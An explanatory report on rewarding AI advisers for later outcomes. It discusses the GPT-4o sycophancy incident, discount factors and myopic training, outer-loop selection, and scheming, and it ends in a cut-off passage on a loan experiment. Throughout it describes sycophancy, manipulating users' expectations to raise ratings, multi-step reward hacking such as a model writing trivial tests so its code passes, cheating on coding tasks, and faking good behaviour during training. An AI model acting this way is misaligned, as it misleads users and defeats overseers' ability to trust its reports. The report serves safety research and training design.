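# Rewarding AI Systems for Later Outcomes: Incentives to Steer Results and Manipulate Users

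## Why train on outcomes, and what could go wrong

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the system to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score can come immediately, from someone who reads the answer and says whether they like it, or later, after a user has acted on the answer and seen the result. Most training of assistants has relied on immediate scores, which are easy to collect in large numbers. They work less well for advice, because its value depends mostly on what happens to the people who take it. Scoring advice by its later results fixes this problem, but a system rewarded when a user reports a good outcome a month later can sometimes earn that reward by getting the user to report a good outcome that didn't happen.

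*Immediate feedback* is a rating that someone gives at the end of an interaction, before anyone knows its consequences. *Outcome reward* is a training signal computed from what happened after the system acted, including what users report later. *Feedback delay* is the time between an action and the observation used to score it.

### Learning from scores

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the *agent* learns by trial and error from numerical scores. At each step the agent observes something about its situation and takes an action. The situation then changes, and the agent receives a score called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* specifies the probability of each possible action given anything the agent might observe. For a chat assistant, the observation is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the policy is the trained model. An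 *episode* is one complete run, such as a single conversation or a conversation plus the month after it. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

Designers often count later rewards for less. They do so with a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step of waiting:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

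If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives 30 days later counts for about 74% as much as an immediate one. If γ is 0.9, it counts for about 4% as much. If γ is 1, rewards are added up without discounting.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers base the reward on people's judgments. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose which candidate responses they prefer, and training makes similar responses more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on optimizing language models for users' well-being, acknowledge that this works when a rater can judge success immediately, for instance by checking whether code runs. In practice a company combines several signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals for ChatGPT are meant to measure, among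 other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weights matter as much as the signals, since a small change in the weights can let one signal dominate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened in spring 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and endorsed their views without good grounds. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article that credits Bloomberg for the case, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations praising hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised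 that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two different explanations that week. In the earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how long a period it meant or how it would measure satisfaction at the end of that period.

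The account of 2 May is more specific. The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together, OpenAI believed, they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply. The company called this an early assessment. Neither account describes a test in which engineers removed the changes one at a time, so how much the thumbs signal contributed remains unknown. The episode is decent evidence that immediate approval can push a model toward pleasing people, though it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

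OpenAI's checks before launch also failed. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well. It later called that decision wrong. The user trial had measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would naturally do well on it.

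The timing of feedback may not have been the main problem. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, relays a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. If he is right, part of the remedy is to have someone else rate the answer, and asking the same user again a month later would not fix that part of the problem.

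Still, evidence suggests the problem is not limited to one update. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which models endorsed questionable framings far more often than people did, and research in which users readily took an assistant's personal advice but their well-being did not improve. Experiments have also found that users' satisfaction can rise while their results worsen.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It added that the company pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and takes their return as a sign of usefulness. A return visit is a later outcome, but counting visits does not distinguish people who come back because the last answer solved a problem from people who have grown used to the praise.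 GPT-4o raised a similar doubt. OpenAI (2026) announced in January 2026 that the model would leave ChatGPT the following month, having withdrawn it once before and then restored it when some paying users asked for more time. Their request may have reflected attachment, usefulness or both, and their long experience with the product does not by itself show which.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the public document that sets out how its models should behave, cites a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The commitment leaves open how to measure that benefit. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI added to ordinary training a small share of synthetic conversations that reward traits such as honesty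 and concern for human welfare. Their model outperformed an equal-compute baseline on 44 of 53 benchmarks. This method is more an alternative to outcome reward than a version of it, because it scores the model's conduct in an invented conversation, not the results a real user reports after following its advice. The designers therefore have to know beforehand which conduct helps people.

### An adviser scored after 30 days

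Suppose an AI adviser helps a user choose a laptop for editing video. The operator can score the adviser by asking the user to rate the chat from 1 to 5 as it ends, or by asking 30 days later, on the same scale, how well the choice has worked out.

Suppose a user already likes a slim laptop that will overheat under their workload. If the AI adviser praises it, the user rates the advice 5 at the end of the chat, but 2 after a month of stalled exports. If the adviser warns that the laptop can't do the work and recommends a heavier one, the user is a little disappointed and gives a 3, then a 4 after a month. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar. Training on the 30-day rating instead of the end-of-chat rating teaches the adviser to be candid rather than to praise the user's choice.

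This is a good argument for outcome reward, and Anderson and colleagues apply it to life advice in general. They argue that a therapist or mentor earns trust partly by saying unwelcome things, and that providers should offer at least one opt-in mode that rewards later results, such as reduced regret and steady progress toward a goal.

Training on later outcomes makes it hard to work out which earlier action deserves credit for a result, a problem reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment. If an AI adviser recommends a laptop, the user's opinion of it a month later depends on the adviser, but also on a software update, a spilled coffee and a change of job. Each purchase yields only one rating, and some users never reply. As the wait grows, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training drifts toward more plentiful signals, such as engagement. An operator who wants to score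 results at 30 days may therefore end up scoring a proxy measured on day one.

### What lies on the path to the reward

The delay also changes which parts of the world can affect the adviser's score. With 30-day scoring the main causal chain runs like this:

advice → user's beliefs → user's decision → result → later report → score

The advice changes what the user believes about laptops, and those beliefs shape the purchase. The purchase leads to a month of good or bad editing, which the user describes in a report that the operator turns into a number. The user's beliefs also affect the report directly, because people judge a purchase against what they expected of it. When the user instead rates the chat as it ends, the chain is much shorter, because the advice changes the user's beliefs and those beliefs shape the rating, which becomes the score.

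*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines these drawings, called causal influence diagrams, as graphs whose arrows all stand for causal influence and never form a loop. Decision nodes mark the agent's choices, utility nodes mark the quantity it maximizes, and chance nodes mark everything else. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses, and its policy can depend only on that information. In the laptop example, the advice is the decision node and the score is the utility node. Although the user chooses what to buy, the purchase is a chance node because the adviser does not make that choice.

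An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable when it can gain reward by influencing that variable. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), the agent must be able to cause some event, and that event must increase the reward the agent observes. We can therefore use the graph alone to test whether this incentive is possible. There must be a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, from the agent's action through the variable to its reward.

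The test gives different results for the two ways of scoring. When the user rates the chat as it ends, the laptop has not yet arrived, so no path runs from the advice through the laptop's performance to the score. The adviser can gain by changing the user's beliefs, but not by changing how the month goes or what the user later says about it. With 30-day scoring, the user's beliefs, the laptop's performance, how the month goes and what the user later says all lie on a path from the advice to the score. The user's budget is on no such path under either scheme, because it was fixed before the chat. The advice may well cause a colleague to envy the new laptop, but that envy is not on such a path either, as long as it doesn't affect the score.

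The 2019 paper uses a different test, for what it calls an intervention incentive. A variable passes this test if control over it would be worth having, even if the agent's decision cannot affect it. The user's prior budget can pass, because a bigger budget might well lead to a better laptop and a higher score. A test that starts from what the agent can affect is more useful for checking a training scheme.

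Some influence is harmless. Suppose the adviser asks which editing software the user runs, and the answer affects the score only through the adviser's later advice. Everitt and colleagues explain that the adviser's only instrumental reason to influence the answer is then to make it more informative, for example by asking a clearer question.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one exists, because an arrow from result to report means only that the report *can* depend on the result. If a particular user gives everything a 5, the arrow is still there, but that user's reports do not depend on the results. Even where an incentive exists, a trained system may not act on it, since training may never find the behaviour that increases reward. Everitt and colleagues expect these incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them, but do not specify what sort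 of capability that takes. They model an agent that learns while it is deployed, and expect much of the analysis to carry over to systems that gather data first and learn from it afterwards, but leave the details open.

An incentive can be ruled out this way only if the diagram isn't missing any arrows that matter. Suppose the operator who collects ratings at the end of each chat also adds up a user's ratings across several chats and credits the total to the first. The laptop's performance can then affect the first chat's score by changing the user's mood, and so their rating, in the second chat.

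### The central argument

The worry about outcome reward can now be put as an argument:

1. Scoring an action later puts more variables on the path from the action to the reward.
2. Optimization favours whatever raises the score, by whichever route.
3. Some of the variables on the path are easier to change than the benefit the designer had in mind.

So training on later outcomes can favour a system that changes those variables in place of providing the benefit.

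The laptop adviser has a third option. It can recommend the slim machine and tell the user that every laptop runs hot and that slow exports are a sign of careful processing. The user now expects little, so they are content and give a 5 after a month. This is higher than the 4 for candid advice, even though the user has the wrong laptop. This is *reward hacking*, getting high reward through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it. Some forms need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

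Premise 1 is hardly in dispute, provided that the later score depends on what happens in the meantime. Immediate feedback also depends on variables a system can influence, though fewer of them. These include the user's beliefs and mood, and GPT-4o's flattery worked through these alone. Moving to 30-day scoring lengthens the list of things worth influencing, but the longer list at least includes the real result.

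Premise 2 is true by definition for a perfect optimizer, but for actual training it is an empirical claim. The GPT-4o episode partly supports it, since a signal that OpenAI added for good reasons probably helped produce behavior that nobody there had asked for. The difficulty of credit assignment is a reason to doubt it. If a rating after 30 days is too noisy for an adviser to learn which laptops work, it may also be too noisy for the adviser to learn to manage expectations. But if an operator improves the signal enough for the adviser to learn the first, the adviser may learn the second as well.

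Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, and the answer surely varies with the subject. It is probably much easier to talk someone into feeling that they were right to leave a job than into enjoying a computer that shuts down every hour. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that reinforcement learning agents of the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering with their rewards. Their nearest present-day case was Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". They expected the problem to grow with capability but thought designers could avoid it, and most of their paper describes ways to build agents that have no instrumental goal of tampering, however capable they become.

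This premise matters for the measures that Anderson and colleagues favour, such as reduced regret. Reducing regret is a sensible goal for an adviser, and psychologists have validated instruments for measuring several such outcomes. But an adviser can reduce a user's regret either by helping them choose well or by persuading them afterwards that they did, and a regret questionnaire may show the same improvement in both cases.

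## Working out how far ahead a training scheme makes an agent look

An AI adviser that seeks credit for user satisfaction can talk a user out of their regret in a later conversation. Whether training also teaches it to prepare for that conversation during the first one depends on how the operator turns ratings into credit, not on the survey date alone. Three quantities matter, and people call all of them "long-horizon".

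The *feedback delay* is 30 days for the laptop questionnaire. The *optimization horizon* is the number of later steps whose rewards count toward an action's credit during training. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the trained system looks when it chooses an action. An operator sets the feedback delay and the optimization horizon, sometimes without noticing. The planning horizon results from training, and someone has to measure it.

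The feedback delay, the optimization horizon and the planning horizon can each change without the others changing. If the operator sends the laptop questionnaire after 60 days instead of 30, the feedback delay doubles, but each piece of advice is still credited with only its own rating. If the operator goes back to collecting ratings as each chat ends, and credits the first chat with the sum of the next five ratings, the optimization horizon grows although no user waits to give a rating. Instructing a model to write a three-year upgrade plan before recommending anything may lengthen its planning horizon without any change to its training.

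The planning horizon can also be shorter than the optimization horizon. Training across several chats might teach the adviser to close each one with a remark that slow exports are normal, because users who read it give higher ratings next time. The adviser may make the remark out of habit, without forecasting the next chat. The planning horizon can also be the longer of the two. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that agents trained only on immediate reward can still act over long stretches, much as language models trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) write coherent paragraphs. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives another reason to distinguish the two horizons. Once training stops, the agent no longer learns and only chooses actions. Its planning horizon still affects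 those choices, while its optimization horizon only describes how it was trained.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, distinguishes other properties that people confuse with one another: how many steps a task takes, how much text a model can attend to at once, and whether information persists between sessions. An operator can't determine from any of these how far back training assigns credit. For example, an adviser with no memory of earlier chats can still benefit from them because the user remembers them.

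### Serving and setting up

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the discounted return from each step onward. When the discount factor γ is below 1, the weights on successive rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ), so people often read a γ of 0.99 as a horizon of roughly 100 steps. Designers can also cut the sum off after a fixed number of steps. When γ is 0, each action is trained only on its own reward, which is called *myopic optimization*.

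Suppose an agent has two options. "Serve" gives a reward of 1 now and 1 at the next step, while "set up" gives 0 now and 3 at the next step. With a discount factor of γ, serving is worth 1 + γ and setting up is worth 3γ, so setting up is worth more when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, setting up is worth 2.7 and serving 1.9. At γ = 0.3, setting up is worth 0.9 and serving 1.3, and at γ = 0, setting up is worth 0 and serving 1. Only γ, a number in the training code, differs between these cases.

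Setting up later rewards can be harmless. An adviser that spends a turn asking which software the user runs gives up a little satisfaction now to make a better recommendation later. An adviser that spends the turn lowering the user's expectations also gives up a little satisfaction now for more later. The main drawback of a low discount factor is that it discourages the useful question as well as the lowering of expectations.

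### A 30-day rating with the discount at zero

Now suppose the agent acts once and receives a single rating 30 days later, which is 1 if it served and 3 if it set up. The operator trains with γ = 0. Setting up wins by 3 to 1, although serving won above. The discount factor shrinks only rewards that belong to later steps, and here there are none. The rating is the reward for this one action, and it already reflects a month of consequences.

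The effect of setting the discount factor, γ, to 0 depends on how the operator writes the code. If the program counts each day as a step and enters the rating as the reward on day 30, the adviser learns nothing from the rating. If the program instead stores one row per chat, with the rating in the reward column, the rating counts in full. In either case, the operator could truthfully report training on 30-day outcomes with a discount factor of 0.

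*Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-seeming unit the designers call an episode, such as a chat. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action in which the action's consequences can influence the training updates. For the adviser with the 30-day label, the intuitive episode may last ten minutes, but the incentivized episode lasts 30 days. Carlsmith worries that people will confuse the two and take unwarranted comfort from a short intuitive episode.

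A delayed label selects for advice whose effects over the month raise the rating, including effects on what the user expects. On its own, it doesn't give an action credit for what later actions earn. For example, a remark in January's chat might lower January's 30-day rating from 4 to 3 but make the user more receptive, so that March's chat earns a 5 instead of a 3. With γ = 0, the return is 3 with the remark and 4 without it, so training discourages the remark. If the operator adds March's rating, discounted by γ, to January's return, the totals become 3 + 5γ with the remark and 4 + 3γ without it, so training favors the remark whenever γ is above 0.5.

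This protection disappears if the chats are close together. Say the user returns on day 10 and the adviser convinces them that their laptop's slowness is normal. That conversation affects the rating the first chat receives on day 30, so training can reward the adviser for using the first chat to set up the second, even with the discount still at zero. Similarly, in experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, multi-step reward hacking could occur despite myopic optimization when the overseer's approval depended on observed outcomes.

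### How an outer loop undid myopia

Even when each action gets credit only for its own reward, another part of the training process may favour behaviour that raises later rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The "shift" is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, as when a news feed alters its readers' interests. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour more often than chance. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 is meant to keep an incentive that is present from being revealed.

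Their reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting now gives ½ more reward than cooperating, but cooperating now raises the next step's reward by 1. Cooperating therefore earns more discounted reward when γ is above 0.5. Over the long run, an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues trained with γ = 0, so an agent passes the test by defecting. Defection counts as good behaviour here because cooperation stands for investing in one's own future inputs, as an adviser does when it makes a user easier to please.

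The agent in the main version of this test observes nothing and remembers nothing, and its whole policy is one number that sets how often it defects. Ordinary training produced defectors, as it should. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%. Each learner still updated itself with γ = 0, and the rewards stayed the same. Yet large populations with short intervals between rounds of selection often ended up cooperating. Planning ahead cannot explain this, because these agents could not plan.

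Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms and ran a control experiment for each. One is that an outer loop may optimize over a longer period. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized the total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1.

The other mechanism is a correlation between an agent's current action and its previous one. The researchers isolated it by using Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each action, with γ = 0 and no outer loop. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −½. It can then estimate that cooperation is about as good as defection, although defecting would bring a higher reward whichever action it took last. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time. The researchers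 had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result, and without them the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that the failure is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is.

A companion test used prediction instead of reinforcement learning. The learner could predict one random quantity less accurately to make another less variable at the next step. Learners given ordinary training did not make this trade, but those given population-based training often did.

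They propose a remedy called *context swapping*. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and rotate through the copies. A learner that cooperates now leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage over its rivals when learners are selected. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping did not work in their simulated news recommender. They think the copies of that environment diverged, so that what suited one no longer suited another.

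Companies that deploy assistants also have outer loops. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o partly because trial users liked it, which added a selection step on top of the training updates. If a company compares two versions of an adviser for a month and keeps the one with the happier users, it favours any version whose behaviour in week one makes users easier to please in week four, even if each version was trained chat by chat. Reassigning users to the two versions every week would be a form of context swapping, since many of the users one version had made easier to please would move to the other. Reassignment would not help if both versions had the same effect on users.

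It is uncertain how much such selection matters. Carlsmith gives a similar example, in which designers keep whichever of 1,000 game-playing agents does best in its last game, but he expects outer loops to exert much less optimization pressure than the training updates inside them. The agents in the 2020 tests were also far simpler than any assistant. In a more recent experiment on the inner objective, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, write test cases for a programming problem and then write code that had to pass them. The model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass when training credited the first step with the second step's reward, but not when training credited each step only with its own reward and an overseer's approval. This is decent evidence that the optimization horizon changes what a language model learns to do in the earlier steps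 of a task, but it leaves open whether selection among finished versions could bring the behaviour back.

### Does the trained system pursue reward?

So far, this report has used what an agent gains as shorthand for what training favours. Whether the trained system itself pursues reward is a separate question. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that it mostly won't. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He thinks such agents are unlikely because, during training, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can, its network is processing information about trash and cans, so training strengthens its habits about trash. If the robot later works out that a button delivers the reward, it has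 no particular reason to press it, because it has never been rewarded for thoughts about the button.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that optimize for it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for whatever goes along with reward in training, such as reaching the can. This shows that the objection doesn't prove that trained agents will optimize for reward, but they still might, and Turner doesn't claim otherwise.

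Turner's argument is also narrower than its title. It addresses algorithms that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without a learned model of the environment. Turner says he has not analysed what changes when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. That is the case that matters for assistants, because such a model has been trained on a great deal of text about ratings before it receives any. He also expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward a little, but only secondarily. The first commenter on the essay agrees that learned policies are probably not pure optimizers of anything, but doubts that they deviate in the particular ways Turner describes. In the discussion of *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities*, one participant concluded that researchers' own efforts to find effective methods probably do not add enough selection to produce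 policies that care about reward.

Whether the adviser cares about ratings matters less when an operator is choosing a feedback scheme than when the adviser gains a new way to obtain reward. If telling users that every laptop runs hot tends to precede high ratings, training strengthens the tendency to say so either way. But suppose the adviser is given write access to the table of questionnaire scores. A reward optimizer would edit the scores at the first safe opportunity. An adviser made up of habits about laptops and customers would leave them alone, unless it had happened to discover during training that editing them brought reward. Carlsmith suggests a test of this kind, which he calls an honest test, in which researchers let the model manipulate the process that assigns its reward, make sure it knows that it can, and see what it does.

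Carlsmith's main worry also starts from the gap between reward and goals, but it concerns goals that extend further ahead than the training incentives. He uses *scheming* for an AI's strategy of performing well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. A schemer must care about what happens after the incentivized episode ends. One reason he gives for why training on 30 days of consequences could produce a goal that extends to day 31 is that goals don't come with time limits. A model given five minutes for each mathematics problem might come to care that the problem gets solved, and go on caring after the five minutes are up. Similarly, the goal of Turner's robot, getting the trash put away, has no deadline. A model might also measure time in tokens or turns, so that a limit it learned in training wouldn't correspond to a calendar date.

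There are good reasons to doubt that this happens often. Training does not directly push a model toward goals beyond the episode, and it penalizes those goals whenever they reduce reward within it. In Carlsmith's example, a model gets a poor score if it spends its five minutes writing an open letter urging the world to solve the problem sometime this century. Designers can add to this pressure by offering the model a choice between a small reward now and a larger benefit after the episode, then training against the choice to wait. Carlsmith thinks this could work well if done before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with long-term goals might choose the immediate reward to keep training from changing those goals, and the designers would see the choice they wanted even though the goals remained.

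Carlsmith also considers whether training could stretch a short-term goal into a long-term one because a schemer would score better. That would require a path of tiny changes to the model, each improving its reward, and he is unsure that one exists. All this is argument without experiments, and Carlsmith asks for more data. It still suggests a practical lesson for operators, which is that the incentivized episode determines what training directly pushes for but doesn't firmly limit what the trained system cares about. Farquhar and colleagues, citing Richard Ngo, similarly concede that a model with a stable character may pursue reward hacks that its myopic training never encouraged.

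### How far ahead language models plan

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest evidence on whether training over a longer horizon makes a language model look further ahead. The researchers studied small models built like the smallest version of GPT-3. They compressed each model's internal activity on a prompt into a short code, and did the same for its activity just before it produced each later token. Then they measured how much information the prompt code carried about the later codes. If the prompt code carries a lot of information about the code for the tenth token, the model has probably done some work on that token in advance.

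How far ahead the model looked depended on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where most constraints are local, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. On a task of finding a path between two points in a network, it stayed high for later steps. On the shorter paths, the prompt code contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

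Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also compared two training objectives, predicting only the next token and predicting several upcoming tokens at once. Multi-token prediction is a little like a longer optimization horizon. It modestly reduced purely short-sighted processing in places, but they found no consistent difference between the two objectives. Multi-token training was more accurate than next-token training on long paths (85% against 60%) but slightly less accurate on short ones (88% against 92%).

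This is some reason to think that a task's demands affect planning more than how far ahead the objective nominally extends. But it is weak evidence about outcome reward, because the models were small, they were trained on ordinary text prediction rather than reinforcement learning, and "far ahead" meant a handful of tokens. As Carlsmith notes, the usual design of language models also means that next-token training encourages preparing for later tokens while predicting the current one. Both objectives in the comparison therefore extend somewhat beyond the current token.

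*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses training closer to the kind in question, but measures less directly how far ahead an agent looks. The researchers split an agent into a planner, an actor that carries out the steps and a memory manager, then trained only the planner, using rewards that an AI judge gave for whole attempts at a task. Results improved on web navigation, computer control and tool use. This doesn't show that the planner looked further ahead, because it could also succeed more often by choosing better next steps without doing so. Neither study trains one language model twice, with a short and a long reinforcement learning horizon, and then tests how far ahead each version looks, which is the comparison an operator would like to see.

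### Why asking the model does not help much

A shortcut is to ask the model whether it prefers a reward now or later, as psychologists do with people. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven current models a questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. One can estimate a discount rate k from the answers, on the usual assumption that an amount A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. Someone indifferent between $11 today and $30 in a week has a k of about 0.25, while someone indifferent between $54 today and $55 in 117 days has a k of about 0.00016.

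All seven models gave patient answers, with median values of k between 0.0003 and 0.006. Ozer and Nti then told the models that they were under pressure, which raised k 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation. When the same sentence came as a follow-up, after the model had answered the questionnaire once, k rose 12.6-fold over the first answers. In an earlier pilot, one model chose the later payment on all 27 items, then switched to the immediate payment on 21 of them after the follow-up. Ozer and Nti conclude that most of the effect is a response to a conversational cue, because a repeated question suggests that the questioner wants a different answer.

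An estimate that moves that much with the placement of one sentence is weak evidence of a stable planning horizon. The questionnaire also concerns imaginary dollars, and no formula converts k into the γ used in training or into the number of chats an adviser takes into account. Stated choices can also differ from behaviour. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never chose an illegitimate or harmful shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes whose tests contradicted their instructions. The dilemmas and the coding tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it favours watching what a system does over asking it.

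### A checklist for reading the horizon

Reading the code gives the most definite answers, so it makes sense to do that first, then examine the data, and run the behavioural tests last.

1. Find out what the code counts as a step: a token, a reply, a chat or a day. A discount factor of 1 across the tokens of a single reply carries no credit from one chat to the next, while 0.99 across chats carries a great deal.
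2. Trace which rewards enter each action's return. This means checking the discount factor, the point at which the sum stops, and any learned estimate of future reward that the code adds.
3. List everything that selects among versions of the system, including searches over training settings, comparisons between live versions and the launch decision. For each, note the measure, the period it covers and whether users stay with one version throughout.
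4. In the data, subtract the time of each action from the time of the observation behind its label. The longest gap shows how far the labels reach. Count how often the same user had another chat inside that gap, because those later chats can affect the earlier label.
5. Look for labels that pool several chats, such as a monthly satisfaction score copied onto every chat in the month. They carry credit across chats even when the discount factor is 0.
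6. Give the trained system actual choices between serving and setting up, in fresh conversations, and vary the size and timing of the later benefit. Run the same choices on the model as it was before outcome training, since it may have set things up already.
7. Place some of the benefits after the labels' reach. If outcome training makes the system pursue these more often, its planning extends past anything the training directly rewarded. If it passes them up, that is weaker evidence, because a system that recognises the test may have its own reasons to decline.

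## Checking for reward hacking spread over several steps

An agent that learns to set up later rewards can also spread a reward hack over several steps, so Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step reward hacking*, the system takes one undesired action and receives a high reward for it. In *multi-step reward hacking*, it follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are needed for the high return.

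The laptop adviser could hack its reward in one chat or across two. In one chat, it could recommend the slim machine and say that every laptop runs hot. Across two, it could first recommend the slim machine and suggest testing it now and then by exporting a ten-second clip, which is too short to make it overheat. When the user complains about slow exports on day 10, the adviser could reply that the clip results look normal. Suppose the 30-day rating would be 2 with neither the clip test nor the reassurance, 2 with the test alone, 3 with the reassurance alone and 5 with both. Candid advice would have earned a 4, so the adviser gets a higher rating only by doing both.

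A reviewer would find little wrong with suggesting a quick test or with quoting its results, but the first step spoils the evidence that people would use to judge the second. Farquhar and colleagues give two further reasons why multi-step hacks are harder to detect. Possible sequences of actions far outnumber possible actions, and training can find strategies that no human understands. Their example is a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In Go the reward is for winning, so a strange move that earns reward is a good move. When the reward only approximates what the designer wants, a strange move that earns reward may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and an overseer can't always tell which.

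Whether a hack is single-step depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to. If the user replies between the recommendation and the remark about hot laptops, that hack has two steps within one chat. It makes sense to treat whatever a person reviews at one time as a step, since what matters in practice is whether the reviewer could catch the problem from that alone.

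### A model that writes its own tests

In the test-writing experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on short Python problems described in words. For each problem, it first wrote ten tests and then the code. Each test paired an input with the output that correct code should return.

For the first step, a fixed copy of the same model scored each test on whether its input was valid and its expected output correct, but did not check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The main reward for the second step was the share of the model's own tests that its code passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The model could therefore write ten copies of one easy test, get full marks for quality in the first step, and easily pass all ten in the second.

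The researchers used the same rewards in both arms, but passed credit back from the second step to the first only in the ordinary arm. They ran each arm with ten random seeds. The ordinary arm earned more measured reward than the myopic arm, but its code did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. Farquhar and colleagues plot these results without stating final values, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

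Samples of the model's work show how the ordinary arm changed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both arms were writing better code. One problem asked for code to capitalize the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinary arm tested nine single words and an empty string, so none of the tests checked whether the code could handle a sentence. The myopic arm's tests included sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary arm wrote the same test ten times for a sorting problem, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged. Later, it routinely repeated one test and wrote code that returned a constant.

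This is a multi-step hack because returning a list unchanged would fail proper tests, and easy tests lead to reward only once the coding step produces code that passes them. Such strategies also appeared in the myopic arm during training, but the model did not learn them. That arm did not reward test coverage either, so the model's better tests presumably came from habits it already had. If so, cutting the credit between steps preserved existing good behaviour here but did not teach it.

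### Loan decisions with a forbidden clue

The second experiment used the same model to review invented applications for a $5,000 loan. The researchers labelled each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Nationality therefore always predicted the label, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

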